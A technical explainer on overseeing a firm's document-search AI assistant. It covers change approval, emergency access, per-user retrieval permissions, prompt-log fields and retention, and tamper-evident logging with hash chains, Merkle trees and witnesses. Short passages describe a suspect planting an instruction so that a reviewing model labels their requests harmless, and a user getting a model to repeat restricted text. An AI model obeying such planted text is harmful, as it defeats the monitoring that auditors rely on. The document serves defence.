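If Ana edits even a comma after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. Only the deployment program can write to the live instructions, so an engineer who skips the review can't install anything. Someone who can change the deployment program could remove the check, so another team should approve changes to that program.

None of this helps if Ben approves changes without reading them. He is less likely to do that if he sees only the differences, because one altered sentence is easy to miss in a prompt several pages long.

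### Emergency access

If the assistant starts giving harmful answers at 3 a.m., the engineer on call may not be able to reach an approver. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Emergency accounts may bypass the normal authorisation process, so NIST recommends disabling them automatically after a set time.

The firm can avoid many emergencies by letting one engineer restore the last approved version of the system, since someone has already reviewed it. For anything else, the engineer enters a reason and receives emergency update access for 60 minutes. The security team gets an alert immediately, and a second engineer reviews the changes the next working day.

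Emergency access should not include searching the real documents, reading prompt text or switching off the log. With search, an engineer sending one query a second could retrieve up to 18,000 documents in an hour. Frequent use of emergency access is a sign that the normal approval process is too slow or that engineers are avoiding it.

The firm also needs a way to log in when the access token issuer is down. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from "accounts of last resort", which do not expire automatically because people may need them when the network is unavailable. The firm can split the credential for such an account between two people and investigate every use.

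### Searching with the asking user's permissions

The earlier calculations assumed that every employee could query the whole collection. A firm can allow this by accident if the assistant searches with the permissions of the indexing job, which has to open every file. NIST notes in AC-6 that software running with higher privileges than its users can indirectly give them more access than the organisation assigned.

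To prevent this, the index records which groups may open each document. When employee-0417 asks a question, the search system takes the clerk's identity from the verified access token, looks up the clerk's groups and searches only the documents those groups may open. If the system chose the best five passages and then removed the forbidden ones, the clerk might get one passage or none, even when useful permitted passages ranked slightly lower.

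The check also has to happen before the model receives the text. Telling the model to withhold restricted passages is not access control, because the passages are already in the prompt and a persistent user may get the model to repeat them.

A document with no list of groups should be closed to everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default because a mistake then leads to a refusal, which somebody will report. If the default is open, a mistake gives people access and may go unnoticed.

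Permissions copied into an index go out of date. If the index updates nightly, a clerk who leaves the merger team at 10:00 can still search the team's files for the rest of the day. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that store the results of earlier permission checks. The firm can recheck permissions for the five chosen documents against the file store before adding them to the prompt. That would take 400,000 checks a day, or about 14 a second over an eight-hour working day.

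Saved answers need the same check. Suppose the assistant saves an answer it gave the finance director and reuses it when a clerk asks the same question. The clerk's request triggers no search, so a permission check that runs only during a search would miss it.

If a typical employee can open 3,000 of the 100,000 documents, a thief with that employee's access can take at most 3% of the collection, however long the access lasts. But the thief could retrieve all 3,000 in as few as 600 queries, which takes ten minutes at one query a second. Someone who controls 500 accounts can reach every document that any of those accounts can open. Document permissions also have to be set correctly in the file store. If someone opened a payroll folder to the whole firm years ago, few people may have found it, but the assistant will search it for anyone who asks about salaries.

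### Roles in two cloud services

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI offer permissions detailed enough to implement most of the firm's table, but some of their ready-made roles combine permissions that the table separates. The details below are as of 2025, and both companies revise their role definitions.

On Bedrock, `bedrock:InvokeModel` allows a caller to send prompts, while `bedrock:PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` and a matching delete permission control the logging of prompts and answers. Logging is off until a customer enables it. The logs go to S3 or CloudWatch Logs, whose permissions determine who can read them. The ready-made policy `AmazonBedrockFullAccess` allows every Bedrock action, so its holder can send prompts and also delete the logging configuration. A customer can override this with an organisation-wide rule that denies the logging permissions to everyone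 except the logging administrators.

Azure's Cognitive Services OpenAI User role is for people who only need to send prompts. The broader Cognitive Services Contributor role can manage models, read the service's API keys and change its diagnostic settings, which control where logs go. Contributors can't send prompts under their own identity, but they can copy an API key and use that instead. The firm can disable API keys, though a Contributor can enable them again unless a higher-level policy blocks it. In both services, people who are given the convenient administrator role so they can update the system also gain control over its logging.

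### Small teams, role creep and collusion

A company of five can't staff all these roles separately. Two engineers can approve each other's changes, a colleague outside engineering can hold the audit role, and an outside supplier can store the log in an account that neither engineer controls. The colleague may not understand everything in the log. When a small organisation's assessors aren't independent of the system they assess, NIST's remedy is to have independent experts review the results. An outside specialist could similarly review the log each month, although a theft could go unnoticed for weeks.

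Role creep happens when people change jobs and keep their old permissions. An engineer who joins the audit team and keeps the update role then holds two roles that the firm forbids one person to combine. NIST recommends reviewing privileges regularly and notifying account managers whenever someone transfers. The firm can also make every update and audit role expire after 90 days unless a manager renews it. A manager with a long list may renew everything, so it helps to show which permissions each person hasn't used. The review must also include permissions granted through groups, because someone may have one role directly and the other through a group.

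The people who assign roles also need oversight, since they could give themselves every role. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an administrator who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file. The administrator must check whether O'Hara has access, can change who has access, or can change who may make that change. At the firm, a second person should therefore approve every assignment of an update or audit role, and the auditors should see a record of each assignment.

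Collusion defeats two-person approval if the author of a change can choose the approver. Suppose six engineers hold the update role, and one of them and an accomplice in the group want to install a malicious change. Their plan always works if the engineer submitting the change chooses the approver, but works only one time in five if the system picks at random from the other five. Clark and Wilson suggested random selection for this purpose, and NIST recommends rotating approval duties among staff.

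Random selection of approvers loses much of its value if the author can see who the approver is, withdraw the change and try again. If one of five possible approvers is an accomplice, the chance of drawing them at least once in five attempts is 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67%. The system should therefore keep the same approver when an author resubmits a change, which holds the chance at 20%.

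## What a prompt log records and who may read it

An auditor can only use what the system recorded when a query arrived. Suppose employee-0417, the clerk at the hypothetical firm, asks the contract agent to list some renewal dates, and the agent sends the assistant a query at 09:05. A complete prompt log entry would contain these fields.

| Field | Example | Question it answers in an investigation |
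|---|---|---|
| Request and session IDs | `r-58213`, `s-7731` | Which other requests belong to the same job? |
| Caller | `contract-agent` | Which person or program sent this? |
| Delegating user | `employee-0417` | On whose behalf? |
| Role | Query | Which permission allowed it? |
| Access-token ID | `c44a-9e10` | What else did someone do with this credential? |
| Model and instructions | Model version, hash of the instructions | Had somebody changed the system shortly before? |
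| Prompt | "List the renewal dates in last year's supplier contracts" | What did the caller ask for? |
| Documents fetched | Five document IDs with version numbers | What could the answer have exposed? |
| Tool calls | `document-search`, with the search text | What did the agent do besides ask? |
| Answer | Full text | What did the caller learn? |
| Text-token counts | 3,900 in, 420 out | Was the answer unusually long? Does the supplier's bill match? |
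| Filter decision | 12% overlap, limit 40%, released | Why did the filter let it through? |
| Times | Received 09:05:12, stored 09:05:16, sent 09:05:16 | Is this the pace of a person or a script? |

After a theft, a firm that logged the document IDs but not the answer has to assume that every listed document got out. If it logged the answer but not the IDs, it has to work out which document each paraphrased sentence came from.

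The log entry holds the access token's ID and never the token itself, because anyone reading the log could use the token until it expired. The gateway should log refused requests too. If the filter blocks forty answers to one caller in ten minutes, the caller is probably trying to copy documents, and a log of only successful answers would not show the blocked ones.

### Standard field names

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for the data that programs send to monitoring systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models (a span records one operation from start to end). It distinguishes `gen_ai.request.model`, the model the caller requested, from `gen_ai.response.model`, the model that generated the response. It also has names for the conversation ID, the text-token counts and the reason the model stopped generating.

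Logging prompts, answers, system instructions, tool arguments and fetched documents is opt-in. By default, a firm's software may record that a search took place but not which documents it returned, which is the most useful field for detecting bulk extraction from a document collection. Recording that field adds little sensitive text because the convention specifies only each document's ID and relevance score. The conventions for a model call have no fields for the delegating user, role, access-token ID or filter decision, so the firm has to add its own.

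The field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry marks the conventions as "Development" and has moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. Existing tools are supposed to keep using the old field names unless someone changes a setting, so two programs at one firm could log the same quantity under different names. A detector that added up the values under only one name would undercount.

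Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of spans to save space. A one-in-ten sample is enough to measure response times, but it would omit nine-tenths of the requests in a theft, so the prompt log needs to record every request.

### Writing the entry before the answer leaves

The system builds the entry in stages, and each record carries the same request ID:

1. The gateway verifies the access token and writes an opening record with the caller, user, role, prompt and time.
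2. The search system writes down the documents it fetched before the model receives them.
3. The model answers and the filter checks the text. The system writes the answer, the counts and the filter decision, and waits for the log service to confirm that it has stored them.
4. The system sends the answer.
5. The system writes a closing record that says whether delivery succeeded.

An append-only log doesn't allow changes to earlier records, so closing an entry means adding another record. If the records stop after step 1 or 2, no answer went out. If they stop after step 3, the answer may have reached the caller, and investigators should count it as disclosed.

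If the system logs an answer only after sending it, a thief could read the answer and keep it out of the log by disconnecting before the system writes it. Some web frameworks cancel the code still running for a client when it disconnects.

### When the log service is down

If the log service fails, the firm can refuse queries until it recovers or keep answering without a record. With 80,000 queries spread over an eight-hour day, refusing queries for an hour would leave about 10,000 unanswered. But ten minutes without logging would be enough for a thief to take every document that a typical employee may open. An attacker may also be able to cause the outage, for instance by sending very long prompts until the log's storage is full. If the assistant keeps answering during an outage, the attacker can use this method to turn off logging.

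A local buffer avoids most of this dilemma. The gateway writes entries to its own disk and forwards them when the log service returns. If an entry averages 20 kilobytes, a day's entries take up only 1.6 gigabytes. The buffer is easier to tamper with than the main log because the gateway's administrators control the disk, so the security team should get an alert as soon as the buffer starts to fill. Once it is full, the gateway should stop searching confidential documents, but it could still answer general questions, such as how to phrase an email. NIST's catalogue has a similar optional control, under which a system shuts down or runs in a limited mode if logging fails and there is no alternative log.

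Refusing requests while logging is down isn't right for every service. A hospital may prefer an unlogged answer about a drug interaction to no answer. If it allows unlogged answers, it should record the outage and who was signed in during it.

### Streamed answers, retries and long agent sessions

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. The system can't log a complete answer before it sends the first word, but it can log each piece before sending it. With pieces of 50 tokens, a 500-token answer needs ten writes, and a crash can never leave the caller with text that the log lacks. The system has already logged the documents it fetched by then, so the worst case is known even if the stream breaks. Streaming weakens the filter more than the log, because the filter can stop an answer partway but can't take back what the caller has already read. The filter's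 log entry should therefore record where it stopped the answer.

Retries can inflate the number of queries in a log. If the clerk's software waits too long for an answer and sends the question twice more, a careless count shows three queries. The software can mark all three with one retry ID, and the gateway can return the stored answer instead of running the model again. The gateway has to check that the caller and prompt match the original request, or a thief could label 500 different questions as retries of one. Retries also happen between the gateway and the model supplier. If the gateway doesn't log each attempt, the supplier's bill will show more requests than the log, and auditors may mistake a bad connection for a bypass of the gateway.

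Agents usually resend the whole conversation with every step. If each step adds 1,000 text tokens and the log stores every prompt in full, a session of n steps takes up

1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

text tokens. For an agent that makes 400 searches, this comes to 80.2 million, although only 400,000 of them are new. The log can store just the new messages at each step, plus a hash of the earlier conversation so that an auditor can check the reconstruction.

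The contract agent's access tokens last 15 minutes each, so a long session also uses several, and the session ID has to connect the requests made under all of them. The gateway can log only the calls that pass through it. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add logging for those tools themselves. If the agent can also open files on a shared drive, the firm needs the drive's access log to see which files it opened.

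### A published design for audit trails

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a broader record that covers a model's whole life, from training data to incidents after deployment. They propose it because, after something goes wrong, organisations often can't establish which version was live or who approved it, since the evidence is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email.

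The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters report technical events, such as the start of fine-tuning, a change to the live configuration, a request to the model or a triggered guardrail. People use the same layer to report decisions: approvals, waivers of a risk control, and attestations (signed-off statements about, for example, data licences). The store layer keeps these events and decisions in one append-only sequence. The use layer lets auditors verify the sequence, filter it and export evidence, and each export can also become a logged event.

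Every event has the same core fields, including an actor, a time, an event type and IDs for the model, dataset and deployment. An organisation can add rules, such as requiring an approval before every deployment. That rule would have been useful after the Grok incidents, because a search for deployments without approvals would find a change that skipped review.

This log records changes to the system better than it records what callers took from it. It has no core fields for fetched documents or a delegating user, so both would have to go into the free-form details. For requests and answers, Ojewale and colleagues' software stores hashes, the response time and an optional short preview. An investigator who already has an exact text can use a hash to confirm that the assistant gave it out, but can't use one to show that an answer paraphrased the merger file. In the wider design, these events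 can link to fuller logs with stricter access.

Ojewale and colleagues tested little beyond whether the components work together. They released a small Python library that records training runs, web requests and human approvals, along with a sample log it produced. They describe the overhead as modest but give no timings, and their two case studies, a mortgage chatbot and a clinical note-taker, are invented. They treat the confidentiality of the stored log as out of scope. They leave to future work whether auditors would use such a log well and whether its existence would change anyone's behaviour.

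### The log as a target

Full prompts are the best evidence and also the most dangerous thing to store. Employees paste in passwords, ask about their illnesses and draft complaints about their managers. At 80,000 prompts a day, the firm's log would hold about 1.7 million after a month of working days, along with answers that quote documents from every department. A thief who got into the log could read all of this without using the assistant. OpenTelemetry attaches a warning about personal data to its prompt and answer fields. An older version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts to let users turn capture off, partly for privacy.

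The firm can keep less, but each reduction takes something away from a detector.

| What the firm keeps | What a detector can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text and metadata | Wording, copied passages, similar prompts from different accounts | Little, apart from what happened outside the assistant |
| Redacted text and metadata | Topics, phrasing and volume | Which names or numbers leaked; anything the redaction removed by mistake |
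| Metadata with document IDs | Pace, volume, distinct documents, overlap between accounts | What the caller asked for, and whether the answer contained memorised text |
| Nothing after the answer | The current request and any running counters | All earlier text, so nobody can search it again later |

Metadata provides most of what a detector needs to catch theft from a document collection, because the system can count distinct documents without storing prompts. Distillation and the extraction of memorised text are much harder to detect from metadata, because a caller doing either sends many requests and gets long answers, as does a customer translating a product catalogue.

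Redaction, in which a program replaces names and account numbers with labels, works better if the labels are consistent. If the log always shows one patient as `PERSON-17`, a detector can flag 200 queries about that patient without access to the name. The table that links labels to names needs as much protection as the original text. Hashing names without a secret key is not a substitute, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this, except by people who have the key.

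How long the firm keeps its log matters as much as how much it records. If a patient insider takes 200 documents a day, a log that goes back 30 days covers about 21 working days, or at most 4,200 documents. A six-month log covers about 26,000. It therefore makes sense to delete text early and keep document IDs and counts for longer. Metadata can still be sensitive, because a record that someone opened the redundancy policy and the harassment procedure on the same evening reveals a good deal about them.

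### Models first, people later

A firm can open the log in stages if it keeps metadata in one place and encrypted text in another, with a hash in the append-only log to link them. Separate storage also makes it easier to delete text on schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an optional event for storing inputs and outputs apart from the rest of the record.

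Automatic detectors work on the metadata. If one of them has a false-positive rate of 0.5% of requests, it flags 400 harmless requests on a normal day. An auditor under the earlier cap of 40 entries a day would need ten days to read them. A model can read the flagged text first and return only a category, a score and the request ID. If it dismissed 95% of the harmless cases, people would read the remaining 20 under the case procedure that already applies to auditors.

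The people under suspicion write the text that a reviewing model reads, so they can include an instruction to classify the request as harmless. The model should therefore have no tools and a fixed output format, and auditors should read a small random sample of dismissed cases to estimate how often it dismisses a case wrongly. The model also receives the firm's most sensitive text, so the firm should run it on its own servers or through a supplier that retains no data.

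Employees should know what is logged and who may read it. Ojewale and colleagues argue that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that logs should favour metadata over raw text. If a firm says it logs prompts to detect theft and then uses them to measure who works hardest, staff will soon start pasting documents into assistants the firm can't monitor.

### What the model supplier keeps

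The API provider may also keep a copy of every prompt. OpenAI keeps logs by default to detect abuse, but it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Its published terms list several alternatives to the default logging.

| Setting | Prompts and answers in OpenAI's abuse logs |
|---|---|
| Default | Kept for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Excluded, except for images and files in rare cases |
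| Zero Data Retention | Excluded in the same way; OpenAI also ignores requests to store responses |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Kept encrypted; no human review unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Kept if automated classifiers flag them; people may read them |

Customers need OpenAI's approval to use Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, and are then responsible for their own users' compliance. OpenAI can withdraw either option from a customer for particular models by giving written notice, and apply one of the last two settings instead. Safety Retention is meant for investigating or preventing severe risks. Another variant combines Zero Data Retention with automated safety checks and requires storage that the customer controls.

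Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the retention setting. It also stores uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them, because those features aren't eligible for zero retention. If the assistant sends data to an outside tool, the tool operator's terms apply to that data.

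The example firm can use zero retention at the supplier and still keep a full log at its own gateway, which leaves one copy to protect instead of two. The gateway log may then be the only evidence of a theft. Zero retention is worse for the supplier, because if a customer distils its model, the supplier has no text to examine afterwards. That is probably one reason why zero retention requires approval.

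### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. An assistant that ranks job applicants could be high-risk, but one that searches company documents usually will not be.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers of other systems must decide which events are relevant, so a log could plausibly satisfy the article without listing any documents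 the system fetched. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough even for the Act's own purposes, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both minimums apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. OpenAI's 30-day copy would not meet a six-month requirement, so a deployer needs its own log. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that mid-sized companies often have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows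 how to retrieve the logs. Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The official text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

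| System | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk by use, such as hiring or education (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

These rules cover a system already on the market before they start to apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The EU is still negotiating separate changes to its data protection law, which could alter how long a firm may keep the text of its employees' prompts.

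## How a log is made append-only and checked

Keeping a prompt log for six months is of little use if an administrator can edit it undetected during that time. Suppose an engineer at the example firm has used 120 queries to take 600 documents through the assistant, and can write to the disks that hold the log. Write-once storage can prevent the engineer from changing or deleting the log entries for those queries, while cryptography can only ensure that a later check detects the tampering. Neither helps if the system never wrote the entries, so the firm also needs some evidence that its log is complete, which is harder to get than either of the other two protections.

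### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash chain ties each log entry to everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The latest hash is the head of the chain. If the engineer changes entry 3, h_3 and every later hash change, including the head. An auditor who wrote down the old head can recompute the chain and see that the new head doesn't match.

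The engineer can recompute the chain too. H is public and the calculation uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can produce a new chain that is internally consistent. The firm's log grows by about 1.6 gigabytes a day, or 400 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. At 500 megabytes a second, a plausible speed for an ordinary processor, rehashing the full year takes less than 15 minutes.

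The chain therefore protects the log only if someone keeps an earlier head where the engineer can't reach it. If the log service sends its head to an outside auditor every hour, the engineer can alter without detection only the entries added since the last head was sent, up to 10,000 queries at the firm's usual pace. Sending the head every minute reduces this to about 170.

Chains are also inefficient to check. To prove that today's head covers an entry from March, the log service has to supply a hash for every entry since then. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, per proof for a log of 80 million events. The example firm would write 80 million records in a year, at four records for each of its 80,000 daily queries.

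### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a proof can leave out almost all of the log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define one in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) for public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. They note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

Take eight entries, d0 to d7. The log service hashes each one into a leaf, such as L0 = H(0x00 || d0), and then hashes the results together in pairs until only one is left:

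```
                     R8
              /              \
            E                  F
         /     \            /     \
        A       B          C       D
       / \     / \        / \     / \
     L0  L1  L2  L3     L4  L5  L6  L7
```

Each letter above the leaves is a hash of the two values below it, so A = H(0x01 || L0 || L1). The root, R8, depends on all eight entries.

The extra byte at the front is 0 for a leaf and 1 for every node above the leaves. Without it, A would also be the leaf hash of a fake entry made of the 64 bytes L0 || L1, and someone could "prove" that the log contained that entry.

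An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has the root R8 and a copy of entry d5. The log service sends three hashes, [L4, D, E], and the auditor calculates:

1. L5 = H(0x00 || d5)
2. C = H(0x01 || L4 || L5)
3. F = H(0x01 || C || D)
4. R8 = H(0x01 || E || F)

If the last result equals the root the auditor already has, the log contains d5 at position 5. The auditor also uses the position to determine which side each supplied hash goes on. In binary, 5 is 101. The auditor reads these digits from right to left, putting the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0.

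A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log held six entries. In that smaller tree, C had no neighbour to pair with, so the root was R6 = H(0x01 || E || C). The service now sends [C, D, E], and the auditor calculates both roots from them:

- R6 = H(0x01 || E || C)
- R8 = H(0x01 || E || H(0x01 || C || D))

Both results must match the roots the auditor holds. If the engineer had altered d2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different E, and no single value of E would produce both roots.

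Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The table uses SHA-256, and its last column uses Laurie and colleagues' upper bound of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for n entries.

| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Size | Consistency proof, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes | 96 bytes | 4 hashes |
| 80,000 | 17 hashes | 544 bytes | 18 hashes |
| 80 million | 27 hashes | 864 bytes | 28 hashes |
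| About a billion (2³⁰) | 30 hashes | 960 bytes | 31 hashes |

Crosby and Wallach's proofs for a log of 80 million events averaged 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Part of the 3,100 bytes came from the 20 bytes of searchable attributes that each node of their tree also carried.

### Signed tree heads and split views

The log service signs each root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to one version of the log. In Certificate Transparency, the service also returns a signed receipt when it accepts an entry. If the service later can't prove that the entry is in the log, that failure is evidence of a fault. The firm's gateway could store these receipts on a machine that the log's administrators don't control.

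A dishonest operator can still run two trees, giving the gateway proofs from one that contains the engineer's 120 queries and the auditors proofs from one that omits them. Each tree passes all of its own checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this attack, usually called a split view, but leave the remedy outside their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

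The deception fails as soon as somebody compares heads from both trees, because no consistency proof can connect them. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each head on to auditors immediately, and suggest that accounting firms could audit their corporate customers' logs. They warn that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a certain head can tamper with the entries beneath it.

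Witnesses automate the comparison. A witness is a program, run by someone other than the log's operator, that stores the latest head it has signed for each log. The operator submits a new head with a consistency proof from the stored one. If the proof is valid, the witness adds a signature, called a cosignature. The specification *tlog witness* forbids it to sign if the proof fails but allows it to keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct. Whoever runs the witness can see hashes and a count of entries, which show how busy the assistant is but don't reveal any prompts.

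A cosignature shows only that nobody has presented the witness with a conflicting head. The witness's first cosignature for a log doesn't show even that, because the witness has no earlier head to compare. *tlog cosignature* therefore describes readers who require a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses must be dishonest for an operator to get two conflicting trees accepted. With five witnesses and a quorum of two, none need to be, because the operator can get two honest witnesses to sign one tree and two others to sign the other. With a quorum of three, at least one witness would have to sign both trees, which an honest witness never does. With a quorum of four, at least three would have to sign both.

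Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* presents witnesses as the way to give every reader the same history, but public witness services were still immature in 2026. In April, according to Transparency.dev, Google was running a staging witness and preparing a production version. In June, IPng's *Certificate Transparency* listed working test and staging witnesses from an independent operator, with a production witness under construction. A private firm doesn't have to wait for these services, because its auditors, accountants and data protection officer can each run a witness.

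### Keys that change after every entry

Witnesses can't help a machine that has lost its connection to them. The gateway may lose this connection when the log service fails and entries pile up in its local buffer. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe how to protect entries on a machine that an attacker may later take over.

The logging machine starts with a secret key, A_0, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For entry i, the logging machine does the following:

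1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from A_i.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain.
3. It uses A_i to calculate an authentication code for the new head of the chain. Nobody can calculate this code without A_i.
4. It calculates the next key, A_(i+1) = H(label || A_i), where the label is a fixed piece of text, and permanently overwrites A_i.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds only A_5001. Reversing H is impractical, so the attacker can't read the earlier entries or calculate codes for altered versions of them. The trusted machine can compute every key from A_0 and check the whole log. The attacker can still delete entries, but if they delete the last hundred, they can't continue the log from there without the key for entry 4,901, and the trusted machine will detect the deletion at its next contact.

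The method has several weaknesses. If an attacker breaks in between steps 3 and 4, the latest entry has no protection. A backup of the server's memory would contain the key in use at that moment, and anyone who stole the backup could compute every later key. An operator who was dishonest from the start could copy A_0 on the first day, so the method defends better against intruders than against the people who run the server. After a break-in, the attacker also controls what the server writes to the log.

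Schneier and Kelsey say that a machine with a fast and reliable connection doesn't need any of this, since it can send entries to the trusted machine as it writes them. The example firm would therefore stream entries to the log service in normal operation and use changing keys only for the buffer.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the first entry. Their prototype relies on clients and auditors to catch a dishonest operator, and doesn't use changing keys. On one core of a 2.4 GHz processor, it added and signed 1,750 events a second, far more than the 11 or so records a second that the example firm needs. Signing took 83% of the processing time, and they calculated that moving it to other processors would raise the rate to 10,500 events a second.

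Checking old entries was slower. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the full log, because it had to wait for the disk. An auditor who sampled 1,000 entries from across the year would wait about half a minute. The tree for 80 million events took 13.6 gigabytes, which nearly doubled the storage for the prototype's short system messages but would add only about 3% to the firm's 400 gigabytes of prompts and answers.

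### A cloud service compared with a transparency log

CloudTrail is the AWS service that records actions in a customer's cloud account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail can hash every log file it delivers and sign an hourly digest file that lists those hashes. Each digest contains the previous one's signature, so the digests form a chain. AWS signs them with its own private key, so a customer's administrator can't forge a digest even with full control of the storage.

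CloudTrail sends a digest even for an hour in which nothing happened, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. An administrator who deletes an hour's records and their digest therefore can't pass the gap off as a quiet hour, though the records may be lost. If someone disables validation at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January, no digests will ever cover the log files delivered in between. AWS also warns that delivery problems can make the chain look broken for a while, even when there has been no attack.

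Someone has to run a validation command to check the logs, because turning the feature on doesn't check them. The command checks only files that a digest lists, as AWS notes, so a forged extra file in the same storage would not trigger an error. The digests cover only files that CloudTrail delivers, so a firm that wants the same protection for a separate prompt log has to produce its own digests.

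CloudTrail's digests reveal changes to files but don't prevent them. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a write-once setting that can prevent them. In compliance mode, not even the root user, who otherwise controls the entire account, can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period. The only way to remove a locked version early is to close the AWS account, so the person who can do that should not also administer the log.

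Governance mode is much weaker because users with a special permission can override the lock and delete files. The AWS web console requests this override by default, so an administrator with that permission can delete evidence without noticing it was locked.

Even compliance mode protects only existing versions of a file. The engineer can upload an edited file under the same name, and anyone who opens the latest version will read the edited text. An ordinary delete command also succeeds, but it only places a marker on top of the file. The lock preserves the original in both cases, but the firm needs the hashes to tell which version is genuine.

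| | CloudTrail validation with Object Lock | Transparency log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm has to trust | AWS | Enough of the witnesses |
| Prevents deletion | Yes, in compliance mode | No |
| Reveals a changed or deleted entry | Yes, for a whole file at a time | Yes, for each entry |
| Reveals a split view | Not if AWS itself creates it | Yes, unless too many witnesses collude |
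| Data needed to check one entry | Its digest and the full log file | Up to 30 hashes in a log of a billion |
| Reveals that the system never wrote an entry | No | No |

A firm can also combine the two by keeping its tree and entries in locked storage. A firm that worries mainly about its own administrators probably needs only locked storage and hourly digests signed by someone else. Witnesses are worth the extra work when outsiders, such as a model provider's customers, must rely on a log the provider runs. Google's Tessera, a software library for building such logs, is now generally available, according to Transparency.dev.

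### Erasing text without breaking the log

Compliance mode makes it impossible to delete a prompt early, but EU data protection law may require a firm to do so. For example, a patient whose details end up in a prompt may be entitled to have them erased. The firm must therefore be able to destroy the text without changing the tree.

Keeping only a plain hash of each prompt doesn't solve this, because a short prompt is nearly as easy to guess as a name. To guess "Is Anna Berg on the redundancy list?", an attacker could combine the names of all 2,000 employees with 1,000 likely phrasings and hash the resulting 2 million candidates on a laptop in about a second. If one matches, the attacker knows what somebody asked, even if the firm deleted the prompt years ago.

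A salted commitment prevents such guessing. The salt is a random value that the system creates for each entry, and the commitment is

c = H(salt || text)

With a 32-byte salt, the attacker would have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ equally likely values as well as the prompt. The system can then store an entry as follows:

1. It creates a random salt and a random encryption key for this entry alone.
2. It calculates the commitment c and puts only c in the tree.
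3. It encrypts the salt and the text together and stores the result outside the tree.
4. It puts the encryption key in a separate key store.

An auditor checks an entry by decrypting the text and salt, recalculating c and asking for an inclusion proof. The firm erases an entry by destroying the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including those in locked storage and old backups. Every tree head and cosignature stays valid because c has not changed.

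Names and document IDs need the same treatment, since they would otherwise remain readable in the tree forever. Giving them their own commitment and key lets the firm destroy the text after a month and keep the metadata for longer. Two keys per query come to about 5 megabytes a day, which is easy to store, but destroying every copy is difficult. If the firm keeps backups of its key store for years, the data can still be recovered with the backed-up keys.

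The keys also have to be independent of each other. Schneier and Kelsey build their chain over encrypted entries, so an auditor can verify it without reading any text. Their design protects confidentiality well, but all its encryption keys come from A_0, and the trusted machine that holds A_0 can recreate any of them, so destroying one entry's key doesn't erase that entry.

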